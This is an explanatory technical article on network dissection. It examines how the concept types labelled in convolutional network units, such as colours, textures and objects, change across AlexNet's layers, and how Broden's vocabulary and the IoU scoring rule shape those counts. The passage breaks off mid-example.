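# How the concepts detected by convolutional network units change from early to late layers

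## Convolutional layers, units and how dissection labels them

Network dissection is a method for finding out what the internal parts of an image-recognition network respond to. People first outline and name regions in a large set of pictures ("dog", "wood", "leg"). The method then checks where in those pictures one part of the network is most active, and gives that part the name whose regions fit best. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Network Dissection* and applied it to convolutional neural networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time. They found mostly colours and textures in the layers nearest the input, and many more objects and parts of objects in the last layer.

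A convolutional network turns an image into a prediction by passing it through a series of layers. AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012, is the usual example because it is small. It has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three layers that produce the class prediction. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned numbers called weights. A conv1 filter covers 11×11 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 363 weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The filter then moves four pixels, a step called the stride, and the network repeats the calculation. A 227×227-pixel image has 55 filter positions across and 55 down.

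The resulting 55×55 grid of values is the filter's activation map. A high value means the pattern in the filter's weights matched the image well at that spot. Since the weights are the same everywhere, the filter responds to its pattern wherever it occurs. A filter together with its map is a unit, also called a channel or a neuron. AlexNet has 96 units in conv1, followed by 256, 384, 384 and 256 in conv2 through conv5.

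From the second layer on, the filters work on the maps of the layer below instead of on pixels. A conv3 unit therefore receives input that has already passed through conv1 and conv2. It has 2,304 weights, one for each position of a 3×3 window in each of its 256 input maps.

### How much of the image a unit can use

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect its value at one position. It grows with depth even if every filter is small. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) with 2×2 filters, each value in the first layer depends on four input values. Each value in the second layer depends on four first-layer values, which together depend on nine input values.

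For a network whose layers form a single chain, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a closed formula. If layer $l$ has filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, the receptive field after $L$ layers is

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

In words, each layer widens the field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it. Pooling layers count as well. AlexNet has one after conv1 and another after conv2, and each keeps only the largest value in a window three positions wide, with stride 2. The calculation then runs as follows:

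- conv1 has width 11, so its field is 11 pixels.
- The first pooling layer adds 2 × 4 = 8, which makes 19. Conv2, with width 5, adds 4 × 8 = 32, which makes 51.
- The second pooling layer adds 2 × 8 = 16, which makes 67. Conv3, with width 3, adds 2 × 16 = 32, which makes 99.
- Conv4 and conv5 also have width 3 and add 32 each, which makes 131 and 163.

*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) lists the same five values. The last column below converts them to a share of the area of a 227×227 image.

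| Layer | Filter width | Units | Activation map | Receptive field (pixels) | Share of image area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 96 | 55×55 | 11 | 0.2% |
| conv2 | 5 | 256 | 27×27 | 51 | 5% |
| conv3 | 3 | 384 | 13×13 | 99 | 19% |
| conv4 | 3 | 384 | 13×13 | 131 | 33% |
| conv5 | 3 | 256 | 13×13 | 163 | 52% |

Published receptive field sizes vary a little. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists 11, 47, 87, 119 and 151 for its version of AlexNet. The formula gives the same values if the pooling windows are two positions wide instead of three.

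These are upper limits, and the region that affects a unit in practice is much smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this region by taking the images that activated each unit most, making about 5,000 copies of each image with an 11×11 patch of noise in a different place, and recording how much the activation changed. In conv4 the region was about 60 pixels wide, against a theoretical 131. After the pooling layer that follows conv5, it was about 70, against 195. Araujo, Norris and Sim attribute the difference to pixels near the centre of the field having more paths through the network to the unit than pixels at the edge, and therefore more influence on it.

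Long and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They cut an image into 16×16 patches and replaced each one with patches from other pictures that produced similar activations at that point. Bicycle tyres and cats' faces stayed in their places, so the activations mostly reflected the middle of the receptive field. With features from later layers, the replacements looked less like the original but kept its meaning. For example, a cat's eye was replaced by an eye of another colour.

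So a conv1 unit has access to a very small part of the image, and a conv5 unit to half of it in principle and perhaps a tenth in practice. In much deeper networks, a late unit can in principle have access to the whole image. Araujo, Norris and Sim calculate that the final receptive field of ResNet-152, a 152-layer network from 2015, is 1,507 pixels wide, several times the width of the images it normally receives.

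### ImageNet and Places

What a unit learns to respond to also depends on the training images. Most dissection studies use two collections, ImageNet and Places. The relevant version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 object classes. Places has images of scenes such as kitchens, living rooms and coasts. Its subset Places205 has 2.4 million images in 205 scene classes, and Places365 has 1.6 million in 365.

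The same architecture can be trained on either ImageNet or Places. ImageNet classes are mostly names of objects, so an object detector near the output of a network trained on them is not very surprising. Places labels only name scenes, so if a unit in a network trained on Places responds to lamps, it learned to do so without a "lamp" label. Objects are useful for recognising scenes, however. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues took pictures of bedrooms that such a network had classified correctly and removed as much as they could while the network still recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87% of these reduced pictures.

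### Broden and the dissection procedure

Dissection needs pictures in which somebody has marked what is where. Bau and colleagues assembled these from five existing datasets and named the result Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". According to a review, *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), it contains 63,305 images. It remains in use: the experiments in *CE-FAM* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers through concepts, still draw on it. Its concepts fall into six types:

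| Concept type | Classes | Average images per class | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |
| texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |

One pixel in Broden can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that one source dataset labels as part of a cat's left front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. An algorithm assigned the colour names, and the other labels come from the source datasets. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and left out every label with fewer than ten images.

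The six counts add up to 1,376, but the 2017 paper runs each unit through 1,197 segmentation tasks, and the longer journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, puts the total at 1,197 classes directly beside the same six counts. Neither paper explains the gap, and the 2022 review repeats both figures. Words that belong to more than one type may account for it, but that is a guess, and percentages of the vocabulary by type would rest on an uncertain total. (AlexNet also happens to have 1,376 convolutional units. This is a coincidence.)

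The procedure itself has five steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the trained network and record the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit $k$ for each image $x$. The network's weights do not change.
2. For each unit, collect the activations from all positions in all images and find the level $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed. A conv5 unit in AlexNet produces 169 values per image, or about 10.7 million over the whole of Broden, so some 53,000 values pass. That is fewer than one position per image on average.
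3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages. Each value sits at the centre of its receptive field. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$; they form the unit's active region $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare the active region with the annotated region $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$ in Broden, and compute the intersection over union (IoU).
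5. Take the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

The formula in the fourth step is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the bars stand for the number of pixels. The sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same type as $c$. Pictures without any texture label, for instance, do not count against a texture.

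Suppose a unit is scored on the concept "dog" across three images. In the first, the unit's active region covers 400 pixels and the dog covers 600, with 300 shared, so their combined area is 700. In the second, the unit is active on 100 pixels and there is no dog. In the third, a dog covers 200 pixels and the unit is inactive. The total shared area is 300 pixels and the total combined area is 700 + 100 + 200 = 1,000, so the IoU is 0.30. The activation in the second image and the missed dog in the third both lower the score.

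By this standard, 0.04 is a low cut-off, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. On the project page for the method, Bau and colleagues display thirty units from three larger networks as good examples, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. A unit called a dog "detector" therefore does not necessarily find every dog. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many units qualify but leave the relative order of the networks stable. This does not establish whether the mix of concept types within a layer is equally stable.

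A layer often has several units with the same label, so Bau and colleagues also count unique detectors, the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the layer matches. Five units labeled "grass" count as five detectors but only one unique detector. A unit that responds reliably to something Broden has no label for will score poorly, even if its pattern is clear to a person.

Single units match human concepts much better than random mixtures of units do, although earlier work had suggested that the two are equally meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205. They applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256 and loses no information, since a later layer can undo it. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. In the journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained the top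 layers of a Places365 network on rotated and unrotated activations, and the accuracy was almost the same (51.7% and 51.9%), so the rotation made the units harder to label without making them less useful for the task. This is a fairly strong reason to look at single units, although it does not show that a unit's label covers everything the unit responds to.

### Labelling with CLIP

The need for outlined pictures is the main practical limit of dissection. In a 2020 version, Bau and other colleagues replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, but this still limits the labels to concepts that model has learned. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for outlines. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on matched images and captions to give similar outputs for a picture and a phrase that belong together. Oikarinen and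 Weng first use CLIP to score every image in a collection against every word in a list. Then they run the same images through the network under study and average each unit's activation map into one number per image. The unit's label is the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across the collection, with most weight on the images that activate the unit strongly. The method works with any collection of images and any list of words, and the default list is the 20,000 most common English words. On the output units of a network trained on Places365, where the correct name is known, it found the exact name for 58% of the units that could be checked, against 44% for the original dissection with the same vocabulary. For 500 randomly chosen units, evaluators judged 65.5% of the descriptions a good match on average. Averaging the activation map discards the location of the activity,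 so a label may name something that merely tends to appear in the same pictures as what the unit detects. Oikarinen and Weng also note that the method sometimes gives a unit a name that is too high-level, which matters when comparing early and late layers. A plain word list also has no concept types, so the words must be sorted before textures and objects can be counted.

### The question of depth

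Either method yields a layer profile, which is the number of units of each concept type in each layer. A profile with mostly colours and textures in the early layers and mostly objects in the late ones does not by itself establish that the network builds its objects out of the colours and textures. A conv1 unit covers a patch only eleven pixels wide, which is rarely large enough to contain an object such as a dog, so the unit could hardly earn an object label whatever the later layers do with its output. The scoring may also affect the profile, since the same rule applies to a fine 55×55 map and a coarse 13×13 one, and since Broden has eleven colours and several hundred objects.

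## The counts of concept types in AlexNet's five layers

Before dissection automated the labelling, people did it by hand. In a 2014 study, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, to describe the units of two AlexNets. One had learned to classify objects from ImageNet, and the other scenes from Places205.

For each unit, a worker looked at the 60 images that activated it most, with the region the unit responded to cut out. The worker wrote down a theme common to these regions, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", and marked the images that did not fit it. There was no fixed list of words to choose from. The worker then put the theme into one of six groups, ordered from low-level to high-level:

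- simple elements and colours (horizontal lines, blue)
- materials and textures (wood, a square grid)
- regions and surfaces (road, grass)
- object parts (head, leg)
- objects (car, person)
- scenes (kitchen, corridor)

To guard against careless answers, each set also included three images that clearly did not belong, and workers could submit the task only after marking them.

A unit's precision is the share of images that fit its theme. Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2018), gives examples from the last layer of the Places network. Precision was 96% for a unit that a worker named "legs", 84% for "lamps", 70% for "pool table" and 54% for "shrubs". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues counted only units above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer.

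In both networks, the early layers (conv1 and conv2) had more units for simple elements and colours, and the later ones (conv4 and conv5) had more for objects and scenes. For conv1, conv2 and conv5, the measurements come from the pooling layer directly after, which has the same number of units. The Places network had more object and scene units than the ImageNet network, which had more units for simple elements, colours and object parts. In the ImageNet network, the share of part units was largest around conv4. Many ImageNet classes are animals, and in that network's last layer 15 of the 256 units responded to dogs and several others to the bodies or legs of dogs.

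Zhou, Khosla and colleagues published this distribution as plots, without a table of numbers, but the plots' axes give rough upper limits. In Zhou's reprint, the axis runs to 50% of a layer's units for simple elements and colours, 20% for objects and 12% for parts. Objects therefore made up at most a fifth of the units in any layer, including the last, partly because roads and grass were counted in a separate group.

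A second experiment in the same study suggests that the training images matter mainly for the later layers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both networks, half of them objects from ImageNet and half scenes, and picked the 100 images with the highest average activation in each layer. After conv2, the top images were similar for the two networks, with 55% coming from ImageNet for the ImageNet network and 47% for the Places network. They diverged from conv4 on, and in the second of the three layers after the convolutions, the figures were 78% and 24%.

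### Counts and shares by layer

Bau and colleagues dissected the same two networks in 2017 and found the same order. In the journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues list how many units of each type they found in each layer. The percentages below are shares of each layer's interpretable units, meaning units for which people could agree on a description.

| Concept type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
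|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 36 (63%) | 45 (36%) | 44 (18%) | 19 (7%) | 12 (6%) |
| texture | 19 (33%) | 53 (42%) | 64 (26%) | 72 (28%) | 23 (12%) |
| material | 0 | 2 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 9 (3%) | 8 (4%) |
| part | 0 | 0 | 13 (5%) | 17 (7%) | 16 (8%) |
| object | 2 (4%) | 22 (17%) | 109 (44%) | 127 (49%) | 114 (59%) |
| scene | 0 | 4 (3%) | 15 (6%) | 14 (5%) | 21 (11%) |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
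| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

Zhou, Bau and colleagues do not name the network beside these counts, and their text mentions both the Places and the ImageNet version. In the 2017 paper, however, Bau and colleagues state that the raters judged an AlexNet trained on Places205, and their totals of interpretable units match the table's in all five layers. The table therefore describes a scene classifier. Judging by the 2014 comparison, an AlexNet trained on ImageNet would probably have fewer object units in the late layers and more part units.

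Of the 1,376 units, 882 (64%) were interpretable. For each unit, three workers looked at the top image patches, and each wrote a phrase and gave a confidence score. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one with the highest confidence score if the workers disagreed, and asked raters whether it was a valid description of the images. The share of units that passed was lowest in conv2 (49%) and highest in conv5 (76%). The table therefore leaves out about a third of the units, the ones that people found hardest to describe.

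### Where each type is most common

The counts in conv1 and conv5 fit the usual summary that early layers detect colours and textures and late layers detect objects. Colour units fall from 63% of interpretable units in conv1 to 6% in conv5, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. The change is uneven across the layers. The share of object units rises 27 percentage points between conv2 and conv3, but only 15 more by conv5. Object units are already the largest group in conv3, where there are 109 of them, compared with 108 colour and texture units combined.

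The number of texture units grows up to conv4, where there are 72, and then drops to 23 in conv5. Part of the growth comes from conv3 and conv4 having more units. As a share of all the units in a layer, interpretable or not, texture stays between 17% and 21% from conv1 to conv4 and then falls to 9% in conv5. Colour's share falls earlier, from 38% in conv1 to 18%, 11%, 5% and 5% in the following layers.

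Layer size affects the other rows as well, so shares are safer than counts for comparing layers. Colour units are most numerous in conv2, with 45 against 36 in conv1, because conv2 has more than twice as many units. Object units are most numerous in conv4, although their share is higher in conv5. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested the effect of size by training a version of AlexNet with 768 units in conv5 instead of 256. The larger layer detected many more distinct concepts, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. Increasing conv5 to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add many more concepts.

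Part units first appear in conv3, where the number of object units also rises sharply, and they never exceed about 8% of interpretable units. Conv5 has seven object units for every part unit. Conv2 has 22 object units and no part units, which fits poorly with the idea that the network first finds parts and then assembles them into objects. Material units are even rarer than part units. Scene units reach 11% in conv5, a modest share for a network whose only task is to classify scenes.

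The object row includes surfaces because Broden has no separate type for them. In their conference slides, Bau and colleagues show two conv5 units for "mountain" and one for "road", with IoUs between 0.11 and 0.15, and count all three as object detectors. The workers of 2014 would have put a road under regions and surfaces. Counting surfaces as objects may also help to explain the 22 object units in conv2. A unit with a receptive field 51 pixels wide is unlikely to cover a whole car in a typical photograph, but it could match surfaces such as sky or grass by colour and fine pattern alone. Zhou, Bau and colleagues do not list the labels of these units, so this explanation remains untested.

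Several units often detect the same object. In the last layer of the Places network, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a particular kind of lamp. The number of units for an object class correlated more strongly with how often the object was the most informative one for recognising a scene (0.84) than with how often it appeared in the pictures (0.54).

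All these counts come from a single trained network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested the effect of chance by retraining the Places205 AlexNet three times from different random starting weights. The total number of detectors and the number of unique detectors were similar each time. Changes to the training method had larger effects, so the exact shares in the table are specific to one way of training AlexNet. Without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. With batch normalization, which rescales the activations of each layer during training, it had far fewer interpretable units, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%).

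### How people rated the labels

Bau and colleagues checked dissection's labels against human judgement. Raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images for a unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given word or short phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were dissection's labels and others were the ones people had written. The researchers did not tell the raters which were which.

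The second group of raters accepted between 76% and 91% of the human phrases, depending on the layer, even though the researchers had kept only units whose phrase had already passed one round of rating. These rates provide a standard of comparison for dissection's labels, which could hardly be expected to do much better. The table gives the acceptance rates that Zhou, Bau and colleagues report, in percent, with dissection's labels first and human phrases second.

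| Concept type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 44 / 92 | 53 / 80 | 55 / 82 | 42 / 84 | 67 / 100 |
| texture | 26 / 68 | 58 / 81 | 42 / 83 | 54 / 81 | 39 / 96 |
| material | – | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 89 / 78 | 75 / 100 |
| part | – | – | 85 / 92 | 71 / 94 | 75 / 88 |
| object | 0 / 50 | 59 / 68 | 57 / 84 | 65 / 83 | 75 / 90 |
| scene | – | 50 / 25 | 53 / 67 | 29 / 71 | 86 / 81 |
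| All types | 37 / 82 | 56 / 76 | 54 / 83 | 59 / 82 | 71 / 91 |

Of the units that people could describe, raters accepted dissection's label for 37% in conv1, 56% in conv2, 54% in conv3, 59% in conv4 and 71% in conv5. Most of the increase came between conv1 and conv2 and between conv4 and conv5. Bau and colleagues attribute the low rate in conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the good descriptions at that layer.

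Dissection's labels are weakest for textures. In conv5, raters accepted its labels for only 9 of the 23 texture units (39%), but accepted the human phrases for 22 of them (96%). People evidently had a good description for almost all of these units, and dissection usually missed it. Part labels did much better, with at least 71% accepted in every layer that has part units. Several of the other percentages are based on very few units. The 29% for scenes in conv4 is 4 of 14 units, and the 0% for objects in conv1 is 0 of 2.

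Bau and colleagues give two examples of disagreement, both from conv4 of the Places network. Dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk", where people had written "horizontal lines". It labelled another "chequered", a texture, where people had written "windows". In the first case dissection chose a thing found in streets and people chose a simple pattern, and in the second it was the other way round. Both disagreements are easy to understand, since a pedestrian crossing is a set of parallel stripes and the front of an office building is a grid. A unit's concept type can therefore depend on whether dissection or a person labels it. If dissection made one kind of error more often than the other, the whole profile would shift, but two examples are too few to tell whether it does.

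### Whether the types come from people or from dissection

A unit labelled "windows" by people and "chequered" by dissection could be counted in either the object row or the texture row. Zhou, Bau and colleagues do not state which label they used to decide a unit's type.

Some evidence suggests that the counts use dissection's labels. The six rows match Broden's six types exactly. The workers in 2014 had used different groups, with lines and colours together in one and materials and textures in another, so using their labels would have required sorting 882 phrases again. A phrase such as "horizontal lines" also has no obvious place among the six types, yet the rows add up to the number of interpretable units in every layer.

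The project page contains one piece of evidence against this. Bau and colleagues write there that dissection of conv5 in the Places network finds many objects and textures, some scenes, parts and materials, "and a color", whereas the table has 12 colour units in that layer. The page and the table would agree if the page refers to one distinct colour that several units share, or if most of the 12 units fall below the IoU cut-off of 0.04. Automatic labels still seem the more likely source, but the published papers do not settle the question.

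The table assigns a type to every interpretable unit, apparently without requiring a minimum IoU, so under either reading it does not count detectors in the strict sense.

The answer matters most for the early layers. If dissection's labels decided the type, then most units in conv1 are in their row because of a label that raters rejected. The acceptance rates make it possible to test how much this changes the profile, because they correspond to whole numbers of units. In conv1, 44% of 36 colour units is 16 and 26% of 19 texture units is 5. Together these make 21 units, which is 37% of 57, the published figure for the layer. The same calculation for the other layers gives the number of units whose dissection label raters accepted:

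| Concept type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 16 (76%) | 24 (34%) | 24 (18%) | 8 (5%) | 8 (6%) |
| texture | 5 (24%) | 31 (44%) | 27 (20%) | 39 (25%) | 9 (7%) |
| material | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 8 (5%) | 6 (4%) |
| part | 0 | 0 | 11 (8%) | 12 (8%) | 12 (9%) |
| object | 0 | 13 (18%) | 62 (47%) | 82 (54%) | 85 (62%) |
| scene | 0 | 2 (3%) | 8 (6%) | 4 (3%) | 18 (13%) |
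| Accepted labels | 21 | 71 | 133 | 153 | 138 |

The overall pattern stays the same, with colour dominating conv1, texture leading in conv2, and objects leading from conv3 on. Parts stay below 10%. The largest shift is in conv1, where colour rises from 63% to 76% and texture falls from 33% to 24%. Bad labels therefore do not seem to explain the order, at least among units that people can describe, although the conv1 figures come from only 21 units.

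Two other results support the order without depending on this table. One is the 2014 profile, which used only human judgement. The other comes from Zhou, Bau and colleagues, who plotted the unique detectors in each layer of an AlexNet trained on Places365. They used dissection's labels and its usual cut-off, and again found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers.

The level of each type is much less certain than the order. For the last layer of a Places-trained AlexNet, there are at least three published counts of object units:

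- Zhou, Khosla and colleagues matched the workers' words to the object categories of SUN, a database of scene photographs with outlined objects. They found 115 of the 256 units that did not detect objects, which leaves 141, or 55% of the layer. Their categories include surfaces such as grass and floors.
- The table in the journal version has 114 object units, or 45% of the layer.
- Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted only units with an IoU above 0.04 and found 81, or 32%. These units cover 40 different objects. For the ImageNet version of AlexNet, the same count gives 49 units and 21 objects.

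The networks may not be identical, since the slides by Bau and colleagues show the 81 detectors beside a list of 365 scene categories, whereas the other two counts are for Places205. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions, because people can recognise a theme in the images that activate a unit most strongly even if the unit overlaps too little with the outlined objects to pass the cut-off.

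## How the scoring rule shapes the layer profile

Dissection can only name a unit with a word from the Broden dataset. It chooses the word with the highest IoU, which depends on how much of Broden the word covers as well as on what the unit responds to. Some of the shift from colours in early layers to objects in late layers could therefore come from the measurement rather than the network.

### Edges, lines and curves

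Broden has no labels for edges, corners, curves or orientations, so a unit that responds to edges at a certain angle gets either a label for something else, such as a colour or texture, or no label. This matters most in the early layers, where such units are common.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described these units without a fixed vocabulary in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*. They sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families by hand. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is an ImageNet classifier from 2014. For each unit, they looked at the pictures that activate it, artificial images optimized to activate it strongly, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. The last column below gives the closest Broden types.

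| Layer | Main families in the catalogue | Closest Broden types |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | edges at one angle, colour contrasts | colour, texture |
| conv2d1 | edges with less regard to exact position, colour contrasts | colour, texture |
| conv2d2 | lines (about 25% of units), small curves, corners, colours, textures | colour, texture |
| mixed3a | curves, small circles, triangles, borders between fine and coarse patterns, black and white | colour, texture |
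| mixed3b | object boundaries, spirals, S-shapes, fur, small heads | texture, part |

Most units in conv2d0 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast units. Gabor filters are small patches of parallel light and dark bands that respond to edges at one angle. Colour-contrast units respond where one colour meets a nearly opposite one, such as blue next to yellow. According to Olah and colleagues, the first layer of every vision model they had looked at consists mostly of these two kinds of unit.

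Broden's labels don't fit colour-contrast units or Gabor filters well. Its colour labels give the colour of a pixel, so a unit that detects a border between blue and yellow can at best be labelled "blue" or "yellow", which covers only one side of the border. A texture label such as "chequered" applies to a whole picture filled with a repeated pattern, while a Gabor filter responds to a single edge. If AlexNet's conv1 resembles the other first layers, many of the 55 units in its colour and texture rows are edge and contrast units, and "edges and colour contrasts" would describe the layer better than "colours and textures".

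Words missing from dissection's vocabulary can also produce false object units. Olah and colleagues compared their families of units with dissection's labels for mixed3b. Many units that looked to them like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes weakly matched something else, often an object that seemed unlikely at such an early layer. For example, one unit's best match was "cat", but the unit appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left. The same may have happened in AlexNet, where conv2 already has 22 object units and dissection's labels probably determined each unit's type.

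Olah and colleagues call the families in their catalogue ad hoc, have low confidence in some of them, and studied many units for only a few minutes. They also found many mixed3b units hard to place, because these units no longer respond to a simple pattern but do not yet respond to one specific thing. The evidence for the simplest families is better. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, reports finding curve-detecting units in every vision model its team had explored in detail.

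Even with a longer word list, dissection would miss any concept spread over several units, because it measures one unit at a time. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limit of the method. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studied the same early layers with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. It found curve features that the catalogue of single units had missed.

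Late layers also have units that no available label describes well. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which Broden does not name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is so specific that a unit detecting it would overlap poorly with "chair". These missing labels lower the number of detectors counted in late layers, whereas the lack of labels for edges changes the type assigned to units in early layers.

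Dissection does not simply label units as colour detectors when they match nothing else. Zhou and colleagues dissected an AlexNet trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs. The network's input contained no colour, and almost no colour detectors appeared in its conv5. If colour were a default label, they should have appeared there. However, the test covers only conv5, and the question matters most in conv1.

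### The highest IoU a concept can reach

Suppose a unit's active region covers a share $q$ of the counted pixels and a concept covers a share $p$. Their overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two, and their combined area cannot be smaller than the larger. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

A unit can reach an IoU of 1 only if the concept covers exactly as much of the pictures as the unit's active region does. Bau and colleagues do not state this limit, but it follows from their definition.

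The limit is strict for colours. Each of the eleven colours occurs in an average of 59,250 of Broden's 63,305 images, so scoring a unit on a colour uses nearly every image, and $q$ is about 0.005. A colour that covers more than 0.5% of the pixels can have an IoU of at most $0.005/p$, so it must cover less than 12.5% of the pixels to pass the cut-off of 0.04. The last column below gives the share of the unit's active region that must have the colour for the IoU to reach 0.04.

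| Share of pixels with the colour | Highest possible IoU | Share of the active region needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.02 | not possible |

If every pixel has one colour name, the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels. A unit for such a colour qualifies only if about three quarters of its active region has that colour. A unit active only on a colour that covers a quarter of all pixels would never qualify. Neither paper lists how common each colour is in Broden, so it is unclear which colours the limit excludes, though black and brown seem likely.

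The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released with their paper is consistent with this calculation. It adds the unit's active pixels to the concept's pixels, subtracts the overlap, and divides the overlap by the result. Its default settings are 0.005 and 0.04.

The value of 0.005 is approximate, because dissection sets the activation threshold on the small activation map and applies it after enlarging the map. Take a single position with an activation $k$ times the threshold, surrounded by zeros. After bilinear interpolation, the area that still reaches the threshold, measured in grid cells of the original map, is

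$$4\left(1 - \frac{1}{k} - \frac{\ln k}{k}\right)$$

This gives 0.61 of a cell for an activation of twice the threshold and 1.6 cells for one of four times the threshold. Weak isolated peaks therefore shrink and strong ones grow, so $q$ can be above or below 0.005. The largest share a colour can cover and still pass is proportional to $q$, so if $q$ were 0.01, that share would be 25% instead of 12.5%. A shorter workshop paper by Zhou and colleagues describes the threshold as selecting 0.5% of the pixels, which would make $q$ exactly 0.005, but the two longer papers define the threshold over the positions of the activation map.

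Objects can reach higher scores because most of them cover a small share of the pictures. The average object class appears in 491 images and fills only part of each. With $q$ at 0.005, however, a concept must still cover at least 0.02% of the counted pixels to reach a score of 0.04. This probably excludes the rarest objects, since Broden includes labels with as few as ten images.

### How the activation threshold changes the labels

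The ceiling lowers colour scores in every layer, so it does not explain why colour leads in conv1. It could explain part of colour's decline in the later layers, where units also respond to objects and colour labels compete with object labels.

A hypothetical unit responds most strongly to horses and more weakly to anything brown. Brown covers 15% of the pixels and horses cover 0.2%, and both concepts are scored on all images. The unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels at the usual threshold and on 4% at a looser one.

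| Active share | Overlap with brown | IoU for brown | Overlap with horses | IoU for horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.167 |
| 4% | 2% | 0.118 | 0.18% | 0.045 |

At the usual threshold, the unit counts as a horse detector, although brown covers three times as much of its active region as horses do. At the looser threshold, the same unit counts as a colour detector.

Zhou and colleagues found the same effect in real units. They varied the active share from 0.25% to 4% for conv5 of the Places205 AlexNet, and at the looser settings more units had generic labels such as colours and textures. For example, at a loose threshold, the best label for both a painting unit and a horse unit was the colour brown. At thresholds stricter than 0.5%, the number of object units also fell, because the active regions became too small for some objects.

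Zhou and colleagues chose the strict threshold to bring out the specific things a unit responds to, which is reasonable for finding out how a horse unit differs from a painting unit. But the unit also passes its weaker activations, including its response to brown, to the next layer. The finding that 59% of the interpretable units in conv5 are object units therefore holds for the strongest 0.5% of activations, and a looser threshold would probably give a lower figure. Zhou and colleagues show the effect only for conv5, so its size in earlier layers is unknown. It is probably small in conv1, since few objects could score highest there at any threshold.

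### Different images for different concept types

The ceiling on a unit's score depends on which images count, and these differ between concept types. Dissection scores a unit on a texture using only the images that have a texture label. In Broden, all texture labels come from one source dataset, while the object labels come from two others. A unit's texture score is therefore not lowered by its activity on ordinary photographs of streets and rooms, nor is its object score lowered by its activity on the texture pictures.

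Suppose a unit responds to grids. Its active region has a total area of 1,000, with 300 in texture pictures and 700 in pictures with object labels. In the texture pictures, 250 of the 300 falls on pictures labelled "chequered", which have a total area of 2,500. In the other pictures, 400 of the 700 falls on windows, which have a total area of 6,000.

- The IoU for "chequered" is 250 / (300 + 2,500 − 250) = 0.098.
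- The IoU for "window" is 400 / (700 + 6,000 − 400) = 0.063.

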